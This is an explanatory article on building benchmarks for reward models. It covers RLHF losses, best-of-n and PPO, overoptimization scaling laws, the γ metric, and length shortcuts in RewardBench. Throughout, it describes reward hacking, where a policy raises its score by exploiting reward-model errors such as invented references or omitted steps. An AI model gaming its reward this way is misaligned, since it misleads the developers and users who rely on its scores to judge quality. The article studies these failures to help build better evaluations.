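# How to build reliable benchmarks for reward models: resisting reward hacking and comparing several answers per prompt

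## Reward models and how they are tested

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. The score stands in for something slower or more expensive to obtain, usually a person's judgment of how good the answer is and sometimes a check of whether it is correct. Developers of language models use these scores to pick the best of several answers and to train the model to write answers that score higher. When the scores derive from human judgments, this training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it helped produce assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. In reinforcement learning, the language model that writes the answers is called the *policy*.

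Some tasks don't need a reward model, because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against tests. Creative writing and open-ended questions can't be checked this way, so developers use learned reward models and language-model judges, whose scores "remain proxies for the intended objective" (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*). Since 2024, researchers have published benchmarks that rank reward models by how well they tell good answers from bad ones. These rankings have often failed to predict the results of optimizing a policy against the scores, partly because of how reward models compute their scores.

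### Learning a score from comparisons

Reward models mostly learn from comparisons. For InstructGPT, described in OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. In each pair, the higher-ranked answer is called *chosen* and the other *rejected*. These labels are noisy, and labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward model starts as an ordinary language model. Engineers replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs a single number for the prompt and answer together.

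A statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the comparisons to the number. It supposes that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If each strength is the exponential of a score r, then for a prompt x and two answers A and B:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)))

Divide top and bottom by exp(r(x, A)), and only the difference between the scores remains:

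P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the labelers' actual choices become as probable as possible. As Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives line by line, that amounts to minimizing this loss, averaged over all pairs:

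loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when both answers in a pair get the same score, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower.

This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If we add to every score an amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt, then (r(x, A) + f(x)) − (r(x, B) + f(x)) is still r(x, A) − r(x, B), so every probability and every loss stays the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, gives this proof. The data therefore determine the score differences among answers to one prompt, but not the overall level of those scores. If an answer about tax law scores 7 and a poem scores 2, the scores do not show which is better. A benchmark can sensibly test such a reward model only by having it compare answers to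 the same prompt.

The loss also doesn't specify which features of an answer should earn a high score. If longer answers win more often in the training pairs, a score that rises with length will lower the loss. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out that such surface cues do predict the chosen answer in the training data, so a reward model that learns them is correct by the standard of its loss. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) measured this effect using small edits that labelers made to improve summaries. When the edit also made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

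### Kinds of reward model

The model described so far gives one score to a finished answer. An *outcome reward model* learns from single answers labeled correct or incorrect, rather than from pairs, and estimates at each token (a word or piece of a word) how likely the final result is to be right. A *process reward model* scores each step of a worked solution. It needs labels for the steps, and its users must also choose how to combine the step scores into one, for instance by taking the average or the lowest. Step labels can identify a wrong step in a solution that still reaches the right result, which outcome labels alone cannot do.

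A *generative judge* is a language model that receives the question, one or more answers and some grading instructions, and writes a verdict. Many judges are general-purpose models that were not specially trained for grading. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that judges score lower than purpose-built reward models on reward-model benchmarks. The gap is small on at least one of these benchmarks, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which lists a conventional reward model first with 84.1 points and a judge second with 82.1.

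Some policies can serve as reward models themselves. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and showed that the trained policy contains an implicit one. An answer's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the original. The full formula adds a term that takes a lot of computation, but this term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing answers to the same prompt.

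### Best-of-n and PPO

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers from the policy, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. The policy does not change, but every prompt takes n answers' worth of computing.

*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that does change the policy. In each round the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that answers which scored better than expected become more probable. PPO also limits how much a single update can gain by changing those probabilities, which keeps training stable. In RLHF the reward that PPO maximizes is usually the score minus a penalty:

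R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the policy before training. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing into a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those in the reward model's training data.

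As *Direct Preference Optimization* sets out, the ideal policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Adding a shift f(x) to the reward multiplies the weight of every answer to a prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The shift that the training loss leaves undetermined therefore doesn't affect the ideal policy either. A small β makes the exponential steep and moves nearly all the probability to the highest-scoring answers.

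### Reward hacking and overoptimization

Both procedures favor high-scoring answers, and some high scores are errors. *Reward hacking* is when a policy gains reward by exploiting errors in the reward model instead of answering better. *Reward overoptimization* is the stage at which more optimization still raises the reward model's score but lowers true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats overoptimization as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

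An invented example shows the mechanism; its proportions come from a similar one in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). A user asks in which year a bridge opened. In 49% of its answers the policy gives the correct year, in another 49% it gives only the decade, and in the remaining 2% it gives a wrong year together with a reference to a book that does not exist. Let the true quality of these answers be 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The reward model learned from data in which answers with references were usually better, and it scores them 2, 1 and 3. Best-of-n then gives the following averages:

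| Answers drawn (n) | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 2.02 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 2.28 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 2.87 | 0.21 |

Selecting from four answers mostly eliminates vague ones, which improves quality. With a hundred answers, at least one contains an invented reference 87% of the time, and such an answer is then always selected. The KL penalty only delays this problem. Under the penalized objective, the optimal policy's true quality falls from 0.74 to 0.21 when β is reduced from 1 to 0.2.

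An ordinary test would barely reveal the fault. This reward model correctly ranks about 92% of random pairs of answers from the starting policy in which one answer is better. It fails only on pairs with an invented reference, which are rare at first but become common with optimization.

Real reward models behave similarly. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI's researchers trained policies with penalties of varying strength and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavy optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. In other cases, quality can level off instead of collapsing. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, attribute the problem to the policy's text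 becoming less like the reward model's training data as training continues, which forces the reward model to extrapolate.

Newer reward models still have this problem. *HARVE* (2026) reports testing eight openly available models on pairs of answers, one good and one "hacked". The models' average rates of scoring the good answer higher ranged from 68% to 84%. Every model had at least one weak category, and one got only 21% of pairs right on an attack called hedge stripping, where guessing would get 50%. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

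### The RewardBench test

For several years, developers tested reward models mainly on held-out preference pairs. Annotators disagree about these pairs so often that accuracy peaks between 60% and 70%, which makes it hard to tell a good reward model from a mediocre one. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) offered a cleaner test, using pairs in which one answer is better for a verifiable reason, such as a bug or factual error in the other answer.

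Each test item consists of a prompt, one chosen answer and one rejected answer. The reward model scores the two answers separately, and the item counts as a win if the chosen answer gets the higher score. Accuracy is the share of wins, so random scoring achieves 50%.

The main part of the benchmark has 2,985 prompts in four sections:

| Section | Prompts | Typical pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | a strong model's answer against a weak model's |
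| Chat Hard | 456 | a fitting answer against one that looks good but misses the instruction |
| Safety | 740 | a refusal of a dangerous request against compliance, or an answer to a harmless question against a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | working code against code with a bug, or a correct mathematical solution against a faulty one |

A fifth section contains older preference test sets and counts at half weight in the overall score. Lambert and colleagues evaluated more than 80 models. The best scored 89.0 overall, 96.9 on Chat, and 76.8 on Chat Hard.

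Testing a reward model on pairs of answers is easy because it takes only two scores per prompt and no training run. But the test records only which answer scored higher, not by how much, and PPO's updates depend on the size of that gap. It also checks only one pair at a time, whereas in best-of-n a good answer has to outscore every bad answer in the sample. Finally, the answers were collected in advance, so they may be very different from what a policy writes after a few thousand updates.

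These gaps matter because a reward model's benchmark ranking may not predict the results of optimizing against it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that, in mathematics, scores on existing benchmarks correlated only weakly with how well policies performed after best-of-n or PPO. Malik and colleagues, who built the successor to RewardBench, write that benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for successful RLHF. This leaves open what a benchmark must look like for its ranking of reward models to predict what happens under optimization.

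Kim and colleagues compared benchmark designs by how well their scores track γ, a measure of how far reward diverges from true quality during optimization. They drew two design principles from the comparison. First, chosen and rejected answers should differ as little as possible in anything except quality, so that a reward model cannot tell them apart by length or format. Second, each prompt should have several answers from a range of models, so that a high score requires many correct comparisons instead of one.

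Discussions of both principles tend to use "gaming" and "reward hacking" for two different things. A policy games a reward model when it earns a high score without a good answer, as with the invented book about the bridge. A reward model games a benchmark when it ranks the test pairs correctly by using a *shortcut*, a feature that happens to separate chosen from rejected answers but isn't what makes the chosen ones better. This can happen without any policy or optimization. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) relays a warning that RewardBench's mathematics problems may be open to reward hacking in this second sense, because the correct solutions consistently have fewer steps. The two problems are connected, because a reward model that ranks such pairs correctly by scoring short solutions higher carries the same bias into training, where a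 policy can raise its reward by leaving steps out.

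## Measuring reward overoptimization

The bridge example gave the true quality of every answer. In practice, someone has to judge the answers, and because optimization changes them, new ones need judging at every stage and for every reward model. By 2022 researchers had often observed overoptimization, but human judgments were too expensive for them to measure it closely.

### A large reward model in place of people

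Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human labels by using a large reward model instead of people. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and defined its score as an answer's true quality, the *gold reward*. They used this gold model to label pairs of answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as chosen. They set aside a tenth of the 100,000 labeled pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Each of these *proxies* has to learn the gold model's preferences from a limited number of labels, just as an ordinary reward model has to learn human preferences.

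They then optimized policies against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model. A gold score takes only one more model run, so they could measure true quality at as many stages as they wanted.

The training loss does not fix the absolute level of a reward model's scores, so the proxy's and gold model's raw scores are not directly comparable. Gao and colleagues shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. They also rescaled each proxy's scores so that the probabilities implied by its score differences matched the gold model's as closely as possible.

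Best-of-n can also reuse one pool of N answers for every n up to N. If the pool is sorted from lowest to highest proxy score, the answer in place i has the highest proxy score in a random subset of n answers with probability C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the average result over all possible subsets, which is much less noisy than drawing a few.

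### How far best-of-n moves a policy

The natural horizontal axis for such measurements is KL divergence. For best-of-n it follows from n alone. Suppose no two answers get the same score, and give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the policy's answers that score lower. The best of n answers has a rank below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. Its rank therefore has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, whereas a single random answer has density 1. The ratio of the two is the factor by which best-of-n raises an answer's probability, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected answers. Their average log u is −1/n, so:

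KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

| Answers drawn (n) | KL in nats | Square root of KL |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

If the policy sometimes gives the same answer more than once, the formula is only an upper bound on the KL, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as such. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes cases in which the exact KL levels off while the formula's value keeps rising with n. The same happens with the bridge policy if each of its three kinds of answer is a single fixed text. Best-of-100 then has a KL of 3.10, while the formula gives 3.62. The KL cannot exceed log 50, or 3.91, for any n, because the top-scoring answer started with a probability of 2%. Long worked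 solutions rarely repeat word for word, so the formula's error should be small for them.

### The rise and fall of gold reward

As the policies moved away from their starting point, gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy's own score went on rising. With x for the square root of KL, Gao and colleagues found that this formula fits the gold reward under best-of-n:

R(x) = x(α − βx)

α is the initial slope, and β determines how fast the gains diminish. Gold reward peaks at α²/(4β) when x = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at x = α/β. For PPO, the formula x(α − β log x) fits better, although it can't hold for very small x, where its slope becomes infinite.

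The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after looking at n up to 1,000. They then ran an experiment with n up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This test matters because a curve with two free coefficients can fit many different datasets. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimization could go further before gold reward fell. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

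Noise in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Among answers with a given proxy score, the average gold reward then rises by this amount for each extra point of proxy score:

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of each extra point is real improvement. Selection can make the answers worse only if errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring answers, like the invented references in the bridge example. Gao and colleagues, like Pan and colleagues, attribute most of the decline to answers unlike the reward model's training data.

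*Chasing the Tail* (2025) isolates the effect of such errors by reversing a reward model's ranking for only part of the quality range. When the best answers are reversed, results look acceptable at a small KL and then collapse as KL grows. When the reward model ranks only the top 10% correctly, the policy still comes close to the best possible result at a moderate KL. Accuracy on random pairs would favor the wrong model, because reversing the top 10% misranks only about 1% of pairs, while reversing the other 90% misranks about 81%. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation: Are We Barking up the Wrong Tree?* (a conference talk) also reports that reward models of similar accuracy can overoptimize quite differently.

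The true score often rises and then falls as optimization increases, but not always. For example, a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score gets every score wrong but does no harm, because it leaves the ranking intact. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work that derives steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery under various conditions. Gao and colleagues' quadratic can take all of these shapes if α and β have suitable signs, but it can change direction at most once.

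Recent experiments still find that the gold score rises and then falls during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. In its medical experiment, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near training step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training score kept rising and reached 72%.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, newer proxies and n up to 8,192. They wanted to know how much true improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their mathematical model, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of gold rewards, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain in gold reward then cannot exceed:

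σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Moving the policy further helps only until K reaches roughly the logarithm of the amount of data, M. After that, the comparisons contain no more useful information, and further optimization mostly follows the proxy's errors. In the experiments, peak gold reward did grow roughly as √(log M) as the data increased from 600 comparisons to 300,000. Plain log M fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxies, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

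### One number for a reward model

A benchmark needs a number for each reward model, and two curves on a graph are hard to rank. Kim and colleagues therefore defined the degree of overoptimization:

γ = ∫₀ᵏ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫₀ᵏ f(x) dx

Both f and g are fitted curves of the form x(α − βx). The paper calls f the curve of the gold model and g the curve of the proxy, which is the reward model under test. The published values only make sense if f is the gold reward of the answers that the gold model selects and g is the gold reward of the answers that the proxy selects. The paper's appendix plots the latter for each reward model. Both curves are in units of gold reward, so the scores of different models don't need to be rescaled to match. A reward model that selects no better than chance has a flat g and a γ of 1, which is about what the weakest models received. In Gao and colleagues' graphs,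 the two curves are instead the gold reward and the proxy's own score for the same selected answers. If f and g were defined that way, a model that selects no better than chance would have a gold curve near zero in the denominator of γ, and γ could take almost any value.

Suppose selecting with the gold model gives f(x) = x(1 − 0.1x), and selecting with the tested model gives g(x) = x(1 − 0.3x). Suppose also that x goes up to 2.4, slightly below its value for best-of-1,024.

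- Area under f: 2.4²/2 − 0.1 × 2.4³/3 = 2.419
- Area under g: 2.4²/2 − 0.3 × 2.4³/3 = 1.498
- Area between them: 0.922
- γ = 0.922 / 2.419 = 0.38

The tested model's curve peaks at x = 1.67, near n = 43, with a gold reward of 0.83. By x = 2.4 the gold reward is down to 0.67, when the gold model's own selections would have reached 1.82. (Dividing by the area under the lower curve, as the first reading requires, would give 0.62.)

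The definition mistakenly sets the upper limit k to the largest KL divergence, although x is the square root of KL. For 1,024 answers, the integral would then extend to 5.93, but the last measurement is at 2.44. In the example, γ would become 1.31, and most of that value would come from a part of the curve with no data.

As long as g stays below f, γ equals one minus the ratio of the two areas. It is the share of the possible improvement that the reward model's selections miss, so it is related to *policy regret*, the true quality lost by optimizing against a reward model instead of true quality.

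### Measurements on fourteen reward models

Gao and colleagues trained their own proxy reward models, whereas Kim and colleagues tested 14 publicly available ones. Nine of these score whole answers, and five are process reward models, whose step scores they combined by the geometric mean. Two policies, the mathematics specialist MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and the general-purpose Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each wrote 1,024 solutions to each of the 500 problems in the standard MATH500 test set. A reward model must score all 512,000 solutions from a policy to obtain one γ, so Kim and colleagues looked for benchmark designs that track γ with less computation.

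They computed γ against two standards of true quality. The first was a gold reward from the process reward model Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which they chose because it had the best results in best-of-64. The second was an *oracle reward*, which measures whether the selected solution reaches the correct result. Style doesn't affect the oracle reward, but it exists only for tasks with checkable results, and it gives full credit to a solution that reaches the correct result through faulty steps.

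A riddle from the earlier experiments shows why the two can disagree. Gao and colleagues list the answers that one proxy selected when the question was what is full of holes but still holds water. At n = 10 it selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it selected an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34, and at n = 30,000 one about a pothole, which scored 0.55. The gold model thus scored a wrong answer above the right one. The gold score for a single prompt can also change erratically as n grows, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

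These are some of the results for the mathematics policy, with accuracies on MATH500 in percent:

| Reward model | γ (gold) | γ (oracle) | Accuracy, best-of-64 | Accuracy, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM (the gold model) | 0 | 0.42 | 56.2 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.31 | 0.46 | 52.8 | 30.2 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.51 | 0.60 | 46.0 | 29.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 | 0.75 | 39.4 | 28.8 |
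| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 35.6 | 29.2 |
| Beaver-7B-v2.0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 29.6 | 26.8 |
| OASST-Pythia-1.4B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 26.2 | 26.0 |

The usual summary of such a relationship is r², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other explains. From Kim and colleagues' figures for this policy, the r² between oracle γ and best-of-64 accuracy is 0.99 on MATH500 and 0.89 on Gaokao-math, a set of 390 problems from Chinese college entrance exams. For PPO, which they ran with ten of the reward models, r² is 0.75.

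### How much γ proves

The 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because best-of-64 accuracy is close to being one point on the curve that oracle γ summarizes. That curve shows how accurate a reward model's selections are for n from 1 to 1,024, on the same problems and with the same policy. The Gaokao problems are a fairer test because they were not used to compute γ.

The evidence is thinner for PPO, the hardest test. Accuracies after PPO ranged from 26.0% to 30.2%, a difference of 21 problems out of 500, and a single accuracy in this range has a standard error of about two points. Measured by oracle γ, Eurus-RM-7B missed 80% of the possible improvement, yet the policy trained on it did about as well as the one trained on the gold model. The correlation is present in these data, but it depends a good deal on the two or three worst reward models.

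Despite its name, γ measures how useful a reward model is for selection, and both weak and exploitable guidance raise it. Suppose a reward model's curve is half the ideal one at every point, 0.5x(1 − 0.1x). Its selections keep improving over the measured range, so it never reaches overoptimization. Yet its γ is 0.5, worse than the 0.38 of the model above, whose selections deteriorate after n = 43. A model that assigns random scores gets a γ of 1, although no policy could learn to exploit it. A developer who worries mainly about reward hacking should therefore look at the curve itself and at where it peaks.

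Gold γ also rewards agreement with the gold model, including its errors. The gold model's own oracle γ is 0.42, so on average it misses about two fifths of the improvement that a perfect selector would achieve. A reward model with better judgment than the gold model would receive a worse gold γ than an exact copy of the gold model. Gao and colleagues' experiment has a similar weakness because their gold model and proxies belong to the same model family. If they share an error, optimization can exploit it without lowering the gold reward. One alternative is to return to human judgment but use less of it. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses repeated human ratings to try to predict, before any optimization, how human-judged quality will change when a policy moves a small distance.

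The figures for the second policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, should be read with caution. For 12 of the 13 reward models other than the gold model, oracle γ is 1.76 times gold γ, almost to the third decimal. Two separate measurements would not have such a constant ratio, and they don't for the mathematics policy. The gold model also has a worse oracle γ here than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (0.44 against 0.35), even though its best-of-64 accuracy is higher. Kim and colleagues do not explain the constant ratio, so it seems safest to treat the two Llama columns as one measurement until someone does.

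Finally, γ is measured with best-of-n, and KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimization methods. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same change in reward. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n, whereas each PPO update builds on the last, and some of that movement is unrelated to reward. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the proxy's score instead of KL, though PPO reached a higher peak. A γ measured up to 5.93 nats may therefore be a poor guide to a long PPO run. Kim and colleagues' reward models and policies also date mostly from 2024, and none of the reward models has more than 20 billion parameters. Nobody has yet shown that γ predicts as well for the much stronger systems in use now.

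### Comparing distributions over repeated rounds

Developers often don't train a reward model once and leave it. They collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model, and optimize again. Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO gives a rough idea of the benefit. Split a total distance x into k equal rounds, and assume that α and β stay the same each time:

k × (x/k) × (α − β log(x/k)) = x(α − β log x) + βx log k

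The extra term grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so each additional round contributes less than the one before.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 410-million-parameter policy. In the first round, the gold score fell steeply past a KL of about 200 nats and became negative, but in the fourth it stayed positive even at high KL. The best results came from training each new reward model on the data from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from its original state. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization always remained.

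To follow the proxies from round to round, the researchers wanted more than average scores, because an average can hide errors among the few highest-scoring answers, and those errors influence the policy most. They compared whole distributions of scores instead. Every 300 training steps, the policy answered 2,000 new prompts, and both the proxy and the gold model scored the answers. The researchers rescaled each set of scores to mean zero and variance one, so that two reward models differing only in level and scale count as identical. They then computed the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

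MMD² = mean k(proxy, proxy′) + mean k(gold, gold′) − 2 × mean k(proxy, gold)

The function k measures how close two scores are. It equals 1 when they are the same and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The first two terms give the average closeness within each set of scores, and the last gives the closeness between the sets. If both sets have the same distribution, the terms cancel and the discrepancy is zero.

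In every round, the discrepancy first fell as the policy's answers came to resemble those in the reward model's training data, then rose again at high KL, most steeply in the first round. Average scores alone had not revealed all of this discrepancy.

MMD has a limitation too, because it doesn't measure whether the two models give high scores to the same answers. Suppose the gold model scores one answer 1 and another −1, while the proxy scores the first −1 and the second 1. The two score distributions are identical, so the true MMD is zero, yet best-of-2 with this proxy would pick the worse answer every time. MMD can show that a proxy has drifted away from the gold model during training, but a low value doesn't show that the proxy ranks answers correctly. Testing the ranking requires comparing scores answer by answer, which γ does indirectly through the answers each model selects.

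## How differences other than quality inflate benchmark scores

A "large gap" between a chosen and a rejected answer can be a *text gap* or a *score gap*. A text gap is a difference between the answers that has nothing to do with quality, such as length, number of steps, use of headings and bold type, or author. A score gap is the difference between the scores a reward model gives them. Kim and colleagues' first design principle is about text gaps, but both kinds can make a reward model look better than it is.

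### Score gaps

It is tempting to read a wide score gap as the mark of a reliable reward model, especially since PPO responds to the size of the gap. But reward models have no common scale. If we multiply all of a model's scores by ten, every gap becomes ten times wider, yet every ranking stays the same and best-of-n selects the same answers. Even the ideal policy under the KL penalty stays the same, provided that the developer multiplies β by ten as well:

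π_ref(y|x) × exp(10·r(x, y) / (10·β)) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The same score gap can mean different things for different reward models. In theory, the Bradley-Terry loss fixes the scale, so a response that scores one point higher should have a 73% chance of being preferred. But reward models learn from different comparisons, and a judge that grades from 1 to 10 doesn't use this scale. When Lambert and colleagues compared score distributions on RewardBench, they found that the size and spread of the scores varied between models. Few distributions were bell-shaped, fewer were centered on zero, and none were both. A benchmark can still use score gaps if it compares them only within one reward model, as the Ties score in *RewardBench 2* does.

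The gap between scores may also come from a shortcut, which rescaling would not fix. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three one-sentence answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, gets 4.48 from an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong but lowers the score only to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raises its score to 4.66, a change nineteen times as large as the one caused by the error. The wider gap between the correct answer and a wrong one therefore favors the wrong one.

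### Text gaps

A text gap gives reward models a shortcut to correct rankings. Suppose that the chosen answer is the shorter one in 90% of a benchmark's pairs. A rule that looks only at length, and gives shorter answers higher scores, then gets 90%. Now use the same rule for best-of-n with a policy that writes three kinds of solution to mathematics problems:

| Kind of solution | Length in tokens | Share of answers | Correct |
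|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | about 400 | 70% | 60% |
| Sketch with steps missing | about 200 | 25% | 40% |
| Bare guess | about 20 | 5% | 10% |

A random answer from this policy is correct 52.5% of the time. The rule selects a guess if the sample contains one, which has probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. If the sample contains no guess but at least one sketch, which has probability 0.95ⁿ − 0.7ⁿ, the rule selects a sketch. It selects a full solution only if all n answers are full solutions. Accuracy falls to 39% with 4 answers, 23% with 16, and 11% with 64. A reward model that assigned random scores would have kept accuracy at 52.5%, although the benchmark would have scored it 40 points lower than the rule.

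The benchmark would have exposed the rule if its answers had come from the policy. The rule ranks only 39% of pairs correctly when each pair consists of one correct and one incorrect solution drawn at random from the policy's answers, with two solutions of the same kind counted as a coin flip.

Real reward models usually combine a shortcut with some ability to judge quality. Suppose that a model judges a share a of the pairs on their merits and follows the shortcut on the rest, and that the shortcut points to the chosen answer in a share s of the pairs. Its accuracy is a + (1 − a)s:

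| Shortcut points to the chosen answer in | a = 0 | a = 40% | a = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of pairs | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 50% of pairs | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 10% of pairs | 10% | 46% | 82% |

In the top row, a text gap raises every score and narrows the differences between them. The second and third models differ by a factor of two in how often they judge answers by quality, but their benchmark scores are only four points apart. In the bottom row, the same shortcut lowers scores, and a model with some ability to judge quality scores below chance.

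Some visible differences do affect quality, however. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative judge to list the differences between two answers before giving a verdict. The paper counts a difference as material if it affects factual correctness, the validity of the reasoning or an explicit requirement of the prompt. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt specifies them. If a user asks for a two-sentence summary, a ten-sentence one is worse partly because of its length.

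### RewardBench's mathematics subset

The mathematics subset of RewardBench has a text gap much like the one in the invented example. For each of its 447 problems, the chosen answer is a reference solution written by a person, and the rejected answer is a wrong solution by base GPT-4, a version without preference training. The wrong solutions come from PRM800K, a dataset of machine solutions with human labels on individual steps. Lambert and colleagues weight the subset as heavily as all 984 code problems combined, so each mathematics pair counts as much as 2.2 code pairs.

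People who write reference solutions tend to skip steps they can do in their heads. Kim and colleagues found that human solutions average 218.9 tokens, while machine solutions, which spell out each step, average 407.1. One problem asks for the smallest positive k that makes 240k a perfect cube. The human solution factors 240 into 2⁴ × 3 × 5 and states that k must be at least 2² × 3² × 5² = 900. Base GPT-4 takes eight steps, beginning "To start, I want to find the prime factorization of 240", but wrongly treats the power of 2 as already a cube and gets 225. A reward model can rank this pair correctly without checking any arithmetic, just by preferring a terse textbook style to a first-person monologue.

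The source data may contain errors too. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), an earlier paper by Kim's group, cites findings that about 20% of PRM800K's annotations are incorrect. The error rate among RewardBench's pairs needn't be 20%, because the annotations concern single steps and the benchmark needs only a solution that is wrong as a whole. If 20% of the rejected solutions were correct, a perfect judge could only guess on those pairs and would score about 90%. Several reward models score well above that, so either the pairs contain far fewer errors or those models' high scores come from something other than judging the mathematics.

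The scores that Lambert and colleagues published give reason to suspect the second explanation, at least for some models. In the code pairs, the correct and the faulty version often differ by only one or two tokens, so length and style give nothing away:

| Reward model | Mathematics | Code, average of six languages |
|---|---|---|
| OASST-Pythia-1.4B | 95.1 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 72.5 | 97.3 |
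| OpenAssistant DeBERTa-v3-large | 4.3 | 63.7 |

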